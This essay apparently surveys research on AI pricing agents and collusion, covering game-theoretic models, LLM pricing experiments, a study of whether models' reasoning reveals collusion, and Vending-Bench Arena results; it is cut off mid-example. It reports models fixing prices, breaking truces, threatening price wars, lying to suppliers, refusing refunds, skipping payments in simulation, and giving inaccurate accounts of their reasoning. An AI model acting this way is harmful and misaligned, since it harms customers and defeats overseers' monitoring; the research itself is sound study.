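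In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, then compared the results with negotiations between humans in the same setting. The agents' outcomes were, if anything, more varied than the humans'. They depended heavily and systematically on who had written the instructions, even when the researchers paired the agents with different opponents. The researchers call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own aims "machine fluency". In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), they describe it as a possible new source of inequality.

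This qualifies the prediction that agents will make demand more uniform. The shopping agents that concentrated on a few products had almost no information about their owners, whereas these negotiating agents had instructions that differed from person to person. But even detailed instructions leave gaps. One agent in Anthropic's trial bought a snowboard that suited its owner's taste, but he already had an identical one.

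## Why pricing models might keep prices high

In Lu and colleagues' study, sellers using GPT-4o to set prices charged well above the one-round equilibrium when the prompt emphasised long-run profit. Models might keep prices high to avoid retaliation for undercutting rivals, or because competing firms ask the same model what to charge.

### Two sellers and two prices

A small payoff table is enough to compare these explanations. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) adapts it from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022). The table shows what a seller earns when it and a competitor each choose a high or a low price. The number r, between 1 and 2, measures how profitable high prices are.

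| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 2r | r |
| Seller charges low | 2 + r | 2 |

A seller earns 2 − r more by charging the low price than the high one, whatever its rival does. Both sellers charging low is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even though both would earn more if both charged high. At r = 1.5, each earns 3 if both charge high and 2 if both charge low, but charging low always earns a seller 0.5 more than charging high.

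### Punishing a price cut

Now suppose the sellers meet round after round, with no known last round. Each multiplies the next round's profit by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1. Both start with the high price, but if either ever charges the low price, both do so from then on. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger.

A seller that keeps its price high earns 2r in every round, which is worth 2r/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns 2 + r once and 2 in every later round. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

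2r/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + r + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and simplifying gives δr ≥ 2 − r, or

δ ≥ (2 − r)/r.

At r = 1.5 the threshold is 1/3. Undercutting gains 0.5 once and then loses 1 in every later round, so even a fairly impatient seller should keep its price high. If high prices are only slightly more profitable, with r = 1.1, the threshold rises to 0.82.

A shop that changes its prices daily and discounts profits by 10% a year has a δ above 0.999, so patience is rarely the obstacle. Detection may be. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the threshold for a rival that notices a price cut only with some probability m. With the payoffs above, it is

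δ ≥ (2 − r)/(2 − r + 2m(r − 1)).

At r = 1.5, this is 1/3 if the rival detects every price cut, 1/2 if it detects half of them, and 0.83 if it detects a tenth.

High prices can last under these conditions, but sellers may not reach them. Charging the low price in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, and sellers who do not communicate have to find the high price on their own. A language model may find it more easily because, as Keppo and colleagues point out, its training text includes textbook accounts of competition between a few firms. The model's patience can come from its prompt. An owner who asks for the highest profit this week in effect chooses a lower δ than one who asks for the highest profit over ten years.

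### Asking the same model

A shared model could raise prices even if nobody remembers past prices or punishes anyone. In Cao and Hu's theory, both sellers ask one model for a recommendation and follow it. In each round the model is in a high-price mode with probability θ, called its propensity, and otherwise in a low-price mode. Each seller's recommendation independently matches the mode with probability ρ, called the output fidelity. The recommendations are independent coin tosses at ρ = 0.5 and always identical at ρ = 1.

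Suppose θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. Both recommendations are high with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, and each seller receives a high recommendation half the time. A seller that charges a high price therefore finds its rival doing the same 82% of the time, while a seller that charges a low price faces a high-priced rival only 18% of the time. At r = 1.5, the seller earns an average of 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73 in high-price rounds and 0.18 × 3.5 + 0.82 × 2 = 2.27 in low-price rounds. It earns more on average when it charges a high price, even though it would have earned 0.5 more in any of those rounds by charging a low one.

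In general, charging high gives up 2 − r, and a rival's high price is worth r. High prices therefore have the better average if

P(rival high | own price high) − P(rival high | own price low) > (2 − r)/r.

The right-hand side is the same fraction as in the patience condition, because in both cases something has to make up for the 2 − r that a seller gives up. With a grim trigger, the rival's future high prices make up for it, weighted by δ. With a shared model, it is the greater chance that the rival is charging high in the same round. The left-hand side equals the correlation between the two sellers' prices, which works out as

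θ(1 − θ)(2ρ − 1)² / [θ(1 − θ)(2ρ − 1)² + ρ(1 − ρ)].

The table shows how this plays out at r = 1.5 and ρ = 0.9.

| Propensity θ | Rival high when own price is high | Rival high when own price is low | Average profit from high price | Average profit from low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 10% | 2.04 | 2.16 |
| 0.50 | 82% | 18% | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 64% | 2.84 | 2.96 |

When the model almost always favours one price level, high or low, a recommendation of the other is usually an error that the rival did not receive. A seller who follows a mistaken high recommendation is undercut, while one who follows a mistaken low recommendation undercuts the rival.

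The correlation is greatest at θ = 0.5, where it equals (2ρ − 1)². If even that is below (2 − r)/r, high prices lose at every propensity. The critical fidelity is therefore

ρ = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2,

or about 0.79 at r = 1.5.

### Retraining and batch size

Cao and Hu next assume that the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results. After each batch of b rounds, the provider estimates how much more the high recommendations earned than the low ones and moves log(θ/(1 − θ)) by a multiple of that difference. The propensity rises if high prices earned more and falls if they earned less.

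Retraining always pushes the propensity towards zero when fidelity is below the critical level, but above that level there are two stable outcomes. At r = 1.5 and ρ = 0.9, a model that starts with a propensity below about 0.08 drifts to zero, and one that starts higher ends up near 0.92. In the high-price state, each seller charges the high price about 84% of the time and earns 2.84 on average, close to the 3 it would earn if both always charged the high price. Cao and Hu note that the occasional low prices would make the pattern harder for regulators to detect. In the low-price state, errors still produce a high price 10% of the time. If fidelity is perfect, any starting propensity strictly between zero and one leads to high prices in every round.

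These results describe very large batches. With small ones, a series of unlucky results can push a model across the tipping point. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each of several batch sizes, with ρ = 0.85 and a starting propensity of 0.5, well above the tipping point of 0.15. The share of runs that reached the high-price state was 15% with one round per batch, 70% with four, 95% with 16 and 100% with 64. They conclude that infrequent retraining increases the risk of high prices, because more results accumulate between updates. But this is true only of models that start above the tipping point, since larger batches make low prices more certain for a model that starts below it.

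The process could also be slow. Without sampling noise, the propensity in that example rises from 0.5 to about 0.7 in the first ten retrainings. Cao and Hu assume six to twelve months between major releases, so ten retrainings would take five to ten years, although the speed depends on a step size that the theory does not determine.

The effect depends on which profits the retraining compares. At θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, high recommendations earned 2.73 and low ones 2.27, but a seller told to charge high could have earned 3.23 by charging low. If the provider estimated what one seller would gain by changing its price while its rival's stayed the same, retraining would always favour low prices. If it instead rewarded the model for the two sellers' combined profit, retraining would always favour high prices, because each seller's average profit is 2 plus 2(r − 1) times the share of high prices.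 Cao and Hu's rule falls between the two because it credits a seller's own price with profit that came from the rival's price. To predict prices, an economist therefore needs to know both that the provider rewards profit and how it calculates the reward.

Cao and Hu's June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, keeps the critical fidelity, the two stable outcomes and the effect of batch size. The new title suits the theory better because it drops the word "collusion". Many economists reserve that word for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting, and nobody in this theory does either.

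### Learning high prices by trial and error

Before language models, research on algorithmic pricing mostly used Q-learning, a method that starts with no knowledge of the market. The algorithm keeps a table of estimated values, one for each price it could charge after each combination of last round's prices. After every round it updates one entry, moving the estimate part of the way towards the sum of the profit just earned and δ times the best value available next. It also has to try prices at random, often at first and less often later.

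In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two such algorithms compete. Each could choose from 15 prices, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and under typical settings the algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to settle. Their profit gain, measured as the share of the distance from competitive to monopoly profits, was 70–90%. The algorithms had learned to answer a price cut with a temporary punishment and then return gradually to the old price. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%, not much more than the 12% that the grid of allowed prices could produce alone. The gain was also small when the algorithms could not remember past prices. Both results fit the repeated-game explanation.

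At one round an hour, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that newer algorithms, which learn about neighbouring prices at the same time, could reach high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or just under six years. In 36% of simulations, the punishments they learned made a one-round price cut unprofitable. A language model does not have to learn from scratch that price wars are costly, and in the experiments that Cao and Hu cite, models reached high prices within about a hundred rounds.

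Q-learners can sometimes keep prices high without punishing. Banchio and Mantegazza found that the estimates of independent learners tend to move together, which they call spontaneous coupling. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), phases of cooperation then alternate with phases of undercutting, and the cooperation disappears if the algorithms experiment at random often enough. Hadfield and Koh cite similar work in which forcing algorithms to explore more pushed prices towards the competitive level. Coupling resembles Cao and Hu's feedback loop in that the sellers' prices move together and a learner misjudges the effect of its own price. But the Q-learners are separate programs, so coupling does not require a shared provider.

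### One draw for two sellers

Cao and Hu's least obvious assumption is that both recommendations come from a single draw. A deployed language model normally samples each answer separately. If the model drew a mode separately for each seller, the correlation between prices would be zero, high prices would do worse by 0.5 at every propensity, and retraining would lead to low prices. For the prices to be correlated, something that varies from round to round, such as news of a heatwave in both prompts, has to influence both answers.

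Firms often set a model's temperature close to zero to get reproducible answers, and Cao and Hu argue that this raises fidelity and so makes high prices more likely. However, if the model always gives the same answer in the same circumstances, the retraining data has no low-price rounds to compare with the high-price ones. Both sellers might still charge high prices, but only because the model tended towards them from the start.

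A language model may well lean towards cooperating with competitors. Cao and Hu cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which language models cooperated in about 98% of cases when a strategic game was presented as a real business situation, but in only 37% when the same rules described an imaginary world. Because this tendency changes so much with the wording, it is hard to treat as a fixed property of the model, and two sellers' models might not share it if their prompts differ.

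### Obedience, shared providers and feedback

The sellers in the theory also follow recommendations even when they would earn more by ignoring them. Cao and Hu reply that overriding a recommendation takes staff time and defeats the purpose of automation, and that occasional disobedience only lowers the effective fidelity. At ρ = 0.9, both sellers could replace up to about 28% of their recommendations with a coin toss before fidelity fell below the critical level. But a seller looking for profit would undercut whenever the model recommended a high price, rather than disobey at random.

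There is some evidence that firms follow pricing recommendations. Hovenkamp's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* reports that hotels using the pricing software at issue in a US court case were free to reject its recommendations but followed them most of the time. They may have done so to save effort, or because they expected rivals to respond to lower prices, in which case the prospect of punishment also influenced them. However, firms do not always want to respond to shared advice in the same way. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that use the same algorithm to rank compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so they have a reason to pursue different ones.

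Cao and Hu argue that competitors are likely to share a provider, citing figures that ChatGPT has about 62.5% of consumer AI subscriptions and that 92% of Fortune 500 companies use OpenAI products. Neither figure measures how many firms use the same model to set prices, and the amount of overlap matters. Suppose sellers compete with users of the same model in only half of their markets, and in the rest with users of an unrelated model that sets equally high prices. At θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the correlation across all markets falls from 0.64 to 0.32, just below the one-third needed at r = 1.5.

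However, different providers' models may be related, because their training text overlaps and developers train some models on the outputs of others. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) studies firms whose predictions are correlated because they use similar data or pretrained models. It finds in theory that consumers are worse off when the correlation is higher.

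The evidence for feedback into training is the weakest. Cao and Hu point to default data-sharing settings at Google and Anthropic, and to an xAI programme that gives developers credits for sharing data. The default settings mainly concern consumer accounts, but a retailer's pricing agent is more likely to run on a business account. Even if the provider received the data, it would need to learn what each price earned and reward the model accordingly. Cao and Hu suggest that it could infer success from whether sellers keep following the advice, but that signal reflects sellers' satisfaction, which may differ from profit. Without this feedback, a shared model can still give similar advice to competitors, but nothing pushes its propensity to recommend high prices up or down.

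### Forcing a price cut

The most informative test would be to make one seller charge a low price for a single round, restore its high price, and watch its rival's price. A rival that punishes undercutting will keep its price low for some time after the cut ends. In Cao and Hu's theory, sellers consult the model without giving it past prices, so the rival's price should not react. This test would not distinguish a language model that punishes from a Q-learner that has learned to punish, but comparing how many rounds each took to reach high prices would.

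Researchers can also replace one seller's model with an unrelated one. Prices should fall if they were high because the sellers received correlated advice. They could stay high if the threat of punishment sustained them, provided that both models were patient and could see each other's prices. In real markets, if both sellers' prices shifted on the day their provider released an update, that would point to a shared model.

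Keppo and colleagues ran pairs of sellers on the same open-weight model, without retraining it. Prices were 22% above the one-round equilibrium when the prompt gave weight to future profits, and about equal to it when the prompt gave weight only to present profits, so sharing a model was not enough to raise prices. The repeated-game condition predicts this effect of patience, but a prompt about the long run might also lead the model to favour high prices without reasoning about punishment.

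Data from real markets seldom show why prices rise when competitors use pricing algorithms. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by almost a third when a station and its nearby competitors all adopted the algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. This could have happened because the rivals' algorithms had learned to punish each other or because the rivals had bought the same software.

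## Pricing experiments with language models

Some firms already use generative AI to help set their prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as examples. They had language models set prices in a simulated market, where they could change one condition at a time. Many later experiments use the same market.

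### The standard market

Language models set prices for two or three sellers of similar products, which cost the sellers 1 a unit. In each of about 300 rounds, the models choose prices simultaneously, then learn their rivals' prices and their own profits. The researchers ask the models to maximise long-run profit but do not tell them how demand depends on price.

Customers follow the logit choice rule. Seller i sells

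q_i = 100 × exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − p_j)/0.25))

units, where the sum runs over all sellers and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. With two sellers, the formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (Nash equilibrium) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.70 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly price) | 33.7 | 33.7 |
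| Both charge 2.30 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Seller charges 1.66, rival 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can raise its profit from 33.7 to 41.2 for one round by undercutting. With grim-trigger strategies, the monopoly price can therefore last if the discount factor is at least (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) summarises its results with Calvano and colleagues' profit gain, an index that is 0 at Nash profits and 1 at monopoly profits. Because the index measures profit, it can be a poor guide to what customers pay. A price of 1.70 is halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices but scores 0.71. If both sellers charge 2.30, they score only 0.19, although customers pay more than they would under a monopoly. At 2.40 the score is negative, as it would be in a price war.

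### Two prompts with the same goal

Fish and colleagues ran 42 two-seller markets in December 2023 and January 2024. Both sellers used GPT-4, which had done best of the models the researchers tested as a single seller. In each round, each model received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own results, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. Sellers could not communicate, and the researchers did not tell them that their rival was a computer program.

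All the prompts made long-run profit the top priority and asked the models to explore different pricing strategies. In half the runs, the prompt also warned against "actions which undermine profitability". In the other half, it noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" and allowed risky experiments.

Prices ended above the Nash level with both prompts but were much higher with the profitability prompt, as in Lu and colleagues' study. Total profits with that prompt were close to what a monopolist would have earned.

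A profit-maximising seller would change its price after reading the second prompt only if the prompt gave it new information. But when Fish and colleagues asked models with the profitability prompt whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the models consistently answered yes. The wording therefore affected how the models used what they already knew. In some runs with the profitability prompt, prices rose above the monopoly level, which profit maximisation alone does not explain either, because both sellers would have earned more by charging less.

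The retraining loop in Cao and Hu's theory cannot explain the high prices either, because the providers did not use the experiment's queries to train the models.

### Evidence about price wars

Fish and colleagues split the models' plans into 88,419 sentences and searched for "price war" or "pricing war". They found either phrase in 239 sentences (about 0.27%), of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The phrases appeared in about 0.33% of sentences written under the profitability prompt and 0.21% under the other prompt.

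This difference could arise even if the written plans had no effect on prices. To test for an effect, the researchers used "implantation": they returned each simulation to an early round and replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. One of these sentences recommended avoiding "drastic drops in our price". They did this for each seller in all 42 runs, at twelve rounds and with three sentences, for a total of 3,024 interventions. The seller then set substantially higher prices than it had originally.

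The intervention also erased the insights the seller had written, which might have affected prices by itself. But prices fell when the researchers used the same method to implant sentences about undercutting, so the erasure cannot explain both results. The experiment is good evidence that plans to avoid price wars raise prices. It does not show how much of the overall price increase came from concern about price wars, because the models so rarely mentioned them. Fish and colleagues describe this concern as a contributing factor.

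They also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their statistical model, in which a seller's price depends on its own and its rival's prices in the previous round. Both earlier prices had a positive effect on the current one. A seller tended to lower its price after its rival did, and then to raise it again only gradually. The pattern was stronger with the profitability prompt.

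A response like this may still be too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose a seller matches 20% of its rival's price cut in the next round, and this reduction then halves each round. If the rival cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one round, the seller lowers its own price by about 0.05, then 0.03, then 0.01. Under the standard demand formula, the rival gains about 7.4 from the cut and loses only about 5.3 over the following rounds. To deter the rival, the punishment would have to be stronger, or the rival would have to expect it to be.

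Human managers can behave similarly. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high. Less skilled managers favoured undercutting, overestimated how profitable it was and earned less. High prices may therefore partly reflect competent reasoning about competitors rather than a preference peculiar to language models.

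### Repeating the experiment with newer models

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, for sellers that use different pricing agents, and for markets with random changes in demand. They found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid.

Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a similar difference between prompts but lower prices. With the profitability prompt, 76% of the 21 runs ended above the Nash price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, only 29% ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below it. Changing a few words of the prompt, but not the goal, therefore affected whether the models priced above or below the Nash price.

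The two sellers' prices also stayed close together in Garra's runs, even when both were low. Sellers can therefore follow each other's prices without keeping them high.

### Differences between sellers

Competing firms may use different models and have different goals or data. Keppo and colleagues tested how these differences affect prices, using the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They first checked that the models came within 5% of the correct prices as monopolists and in a one-round market. They made sellers patient or impatient by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

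| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient model | 10% |
| One model with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
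| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the theory of repeated games, and pairs of patient models wrote about avoiding price wars. When the two models in a pair differed in patience or data, prices were lower but still 7–10% above the competitive level.

When the sellers used models of different sizes, they took longer to settle on a price, but the final price was almost the same. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, set a high price and the smaller one, with 14 billion, followed. A regulator who encouraged firms to use different models would therefore not necessarily lower prices, because the models might still recognise and follow each other's pricing.

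The increase from two sellers to three is surprising, since an additional competitor usually makes high prices harder to sustain. It may partly be because prices had more room to rise. In the standard market, the monopoly price is 31% above the Nash price with two sellers and 46% above it with three. The gap is larger still with four sellers, so if Keppo and colleagues' market is similar, the fall from 36% to 11% reflects a real weakening in the sellers' ability to sustain high prices.

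### How the model connects to the market

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market where sellers offer identical products, so everyone buys from the cheapest seller. A tiny price cut nearly doubles a seller's sales, which makes undercutting more tempting than in the standard market. In the Nash equilibrium, prices are close to cost.

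The researchers first tested seven learning algorithms that do not use language models. After ten million rounds, the price was near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded an algorithm called UCB. When two copies of UCB competed, the price stayed near the maximum. The algorithms needed a lot of experience, and pairs that learned only from their own profits took 100,000 to ten million rounds to settle.

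Whether language models reached the competitive price depended on how the researchers had connected them to the market. In one arrangement, modelled on Fish and colleagues' experiment, the model saw the full price history and set a new price every round. Two such sellers kept prices high. In another arrangement, which was cheaper to run, the model saw a summary of its past results and updated its strategy only every 25 rounds. It assigned probabilities to a list of prices, and software used them to draw each round's price. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price.

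Bichler and colleagues explain the second result as a simple search. The model favours recently profitable prices and tries only a few higher ones. If a high price fails because the rival is cheaper, the model shifts towards lower ones. Two sellers doing this can drive each other's prices down, even though both would earn more if prices stayed high.

The arrangements differ in several ways, including the information the model receives and how often it acts, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. It still shows another limit on predicting prices from a goal. Two firms could give the same model the same instruction to maximise profit and get different prices because their engineers summarised the sales data differently.

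When Bichler and colleagues mixed arrangements, prices sometimes did not settle. One seller posted a high price, and its rival learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first seller then occasionally cut its price briefly to win sales before returning to the high price. Both sellers could end up charging more than cost. A Nash equilibrium of the one-round game would not predict this cycle.

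### Whether the models' reasoning reveals high pricing

Language models can write out their reasoning, so a regulator might hope to detect collusion by reading it. Lee and Park tested this with nine models in markets with two and three sellers. One of their two prompts emphasised long-run profit, and the other emphasised the extra sales that a lower price might bring.

For the two-seller markets, another model listed every causal claim in a seller's reasoning, such as that its rival's price affected its own. These claims were then compared with statistical relationships in the data, such as whether one seller's past prices helped to predict the other's next price. A separate measure compared how a seller changed its prices with its stated intention to compete or cooperate.

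The model with the highest collusion index accurately reported that it intended to cooperate, but gave an inaccurate account of what influenced its prices. In the three-seller markets, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account and still earned more than Nash profits. All three proprietary models earned more than Nash profits with both two and three sellers.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring reasoning cannot be a sufficient safeguard. Their results support this for a monitor that checks only whether the reasoning matches the behaviour, because a seller can describe its high pricing accurately. But a monitor that looked for an intention to cooperate might have caught the most collusive model.

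GPT-5's perfect match also does not by itself show that its reasoning was good. In the three-seller test, a seller counted as paying attention to a rival if it mentioned that rival's price or strategy in more than about 2% of rounds. Only six links between sellers were possible. The match would be perfect, however poor the reasoning, if every seller mentioned both rivals that often and every seller's past prices helped to predict the others'.

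### Explicit agreements in the Vending-Bench Arena

The sellers in these markets could communicate only through their prices. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending machines at the same location and can also email, trade with and pay one another. As in the single-player version, Andon Labs scores each model only on its own final balance.

The models often made explicit price agreements. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such an agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When a competitor charged less than the agreed price, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war and asked the competitor to restore its prices. This resembles the punishment strategy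 in economic theory.

The theory gives a weaker reason to expect cooperation in the Arena, which lasts one year, than in a market with no known end. On the last day, nobody can punish a price cut, so a self-interested seller should undercut. If everyone expects that, the threat of punishment also fails to deter price cuts on the day before, and so on back to the start. A model that keeps an agreement either isn't reasoning this way or expects that its competitors aren't.

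Breaking a price agreement is also tempting because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost each model $1.50. After its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). If 30 customers a day divided evenly among three machines charging $2.15, each machine would make a daily profit of $6.50. A machine that charged $2.14 and won all 30 customers would make $19.20.

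The other models in that round, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, also broke agreements. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar agreements.

### Single-player and Arena results

Press reports have mixed the results of the single-player test with those of the Arena. For example, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished first in the July competition with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a business alone. In the Arena it came second with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. The broken truces occurred in the Arena, not in the single-player runs.

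The table combines these figures with those from Andon Labs' September post. The first three models competed against each other in July, and the last three in September.

| Model | Average balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Price agreements in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
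| Kimi K3 | Not listed | about $3,200 | Joined agreements and broke one truce |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | None |

Arena balances from different months are not directly comparable because the models faced different opponents. How well a model runs a business alone is only a rough guide to how well it competes. Opus 5 made more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone but less in the Arena. Grok 4.7 did better than Opus 5.5 when each ran alone but finished slightly behind it in the Arena.

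### Different conduct under the same goal

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) provides the clearest contrast between models. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 competed in five games with the same goal. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also finished behind both other models, so its proposals cannot be explained simply by a better understanding of how to make money.

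Five games is a small sample, but Andon Labs also found a difference in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Part of this difference may be because Fable 5 communicated more, sending about six times as many emails to other agents. But the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is even sharper. Opus 5 took part in cartels in every game, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 had different opponents, which may have been less willing to collude, but its repeated rejections show that a lack of willing partners was not the only reason it didn't. It still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers, so it had not become scrupulous about every way of making money.

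The stated goal therefore does not predict whether a model will join a cartel. An economist has to add something to the objective, and the models' reasoning suggests two possible additions. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude on the grounds that it was risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

These motives imply different responses to incentives. Suppose a cartel would add $300 to a model's balance. A model that cares only about its balance should join if it expects a penalty of less than $300 on average and refuse if it expects more. A model that objects to price-fixing may refuse even when there is no penalty. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing only the chance of being caught.

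The models' awareness that they are in a simulation complicates any such test. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation, and Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed messages about prices. Either model might be more cautious in a real shop, or might behave worse there if it believed nobody was checking.

### Warnings, damages and new competitors

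Garra tested whether penalties and warnings could lower prices in the standard market. A warning in the prompt reduced pricing above the Nash level but did not eliminate it. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini was sensitive to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A warning therefore does not reliably override the model's tendency to keep prices high.

Garra then subtracted expected antitrust damages from the sellers' profits, drawing on a theory by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that theory, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price that a cartel eventually charges, while a fixed fine does not change it because the fine is the same however high the price is.

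Suppose two sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.92 in the standard market. Each sells about 36.5 units at roughly 0.45 above the Nash price, an overcharge of about 16.5 per round. If a court catches them one time in three and makes each pay three times its overcharge, each seller's expected damages are also about 16.5. Its expected profit falls from 33.7 to about 17.2, less than the 22.3 it would earn at the Nash price.

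Expected damages brought prices under the profitability prompt close to the Nash level, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that DeepSeek-V3.1 did respond to profit when the incentive was strong and visible in its results. The wording of the prompt mattered more when the sellers faced no such penalty.

Adding an active competitor that priced at random had the largest effect, pushing prices under both prompts below the Nash benchmark for that market. Economists would not expect this from sellers that maximise profit, because at those prices each could earn more by raising its price slightly.

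## Whether competition between AI providers serves users

In Garra's experiment, an active competitor brought prices down. Competition might also improve advice, if rivalry forces providers that each want to steer users to reveal more. The advice game described earlier cannot settle this, because the AI's reward in that game depends only on the conversation, while a drug company that sponsors a medical model also cares which drug the doctor prescribes.

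### One provider with a stake in the decision

Economists study this situation as Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed sender commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, hears the message, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. A deployed language model roughly fits this description because its provider fixes its weights before anyone asks it a question.

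Suppose 30% of patients would benefit from a drug, and the manufacturer's model can identify them. The manufacturer wants as many prescriptions as possible, while the doctor wants to make the right decision for each patient. If the model recommended the drug for everyone, the doctor would ignore its recommendations. The manufacturer does best if the model recommends the drug for the 30% who would benefit and for another 30% who would not. Each recommended patient then has a 50% chance of benefiting, which is just enough for the doctor to prescribe. The doctor is right about the 30% who benefit and the 40% without a recommendation, which is 70% of patients, the same share as if the doctor never prescribed the drug.

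*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this example to n yes-or-no questions, with an AI that gains whenever the user answers yes. If the user would get R₀ answers right on average without help, the rule that is best for the AI leaves them with an average of at most (n + R₀)/2 right answers. R₀ is at least n/2, because the user could guess, so this is never more than 1.5 times R₀. The user can always ignore the AI, so they are guaranteed an average of R₀ right answers, but no more.

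When the answers are independent of one another, the user gains nothing from the AI, as in the drug example. If they are related, the user can benefit, because the AI may be unable to distort its message about one question without revealing something about another. In one six-question example, the user gets 3.1 answers right alone, up to 3.9 with the AI, and would get all six with an honest AI.

### Two biased models with an unbiased average

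In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) add rival providers, who simultaneously commit to how their models will converse. The user knows these commitments and decides how to question the models and what to do with the answers. Collina and colleagues ask how well the user does when the providers' choices form a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two drug companies each sponsor a medical model. Both care about the patient's utility, u, but each also wants to sell its own drug. Let b be 0.2 when the doctor prescribes drug A and −0.2 when the doctor prescribes drug B. Company A's utility is then u + b and company B's is u − b. For one patient, the values might be:

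| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's utility, u | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Company A's utility, u + b | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Company B's utility, u − b | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two companies | 0.4 | 0.6 |

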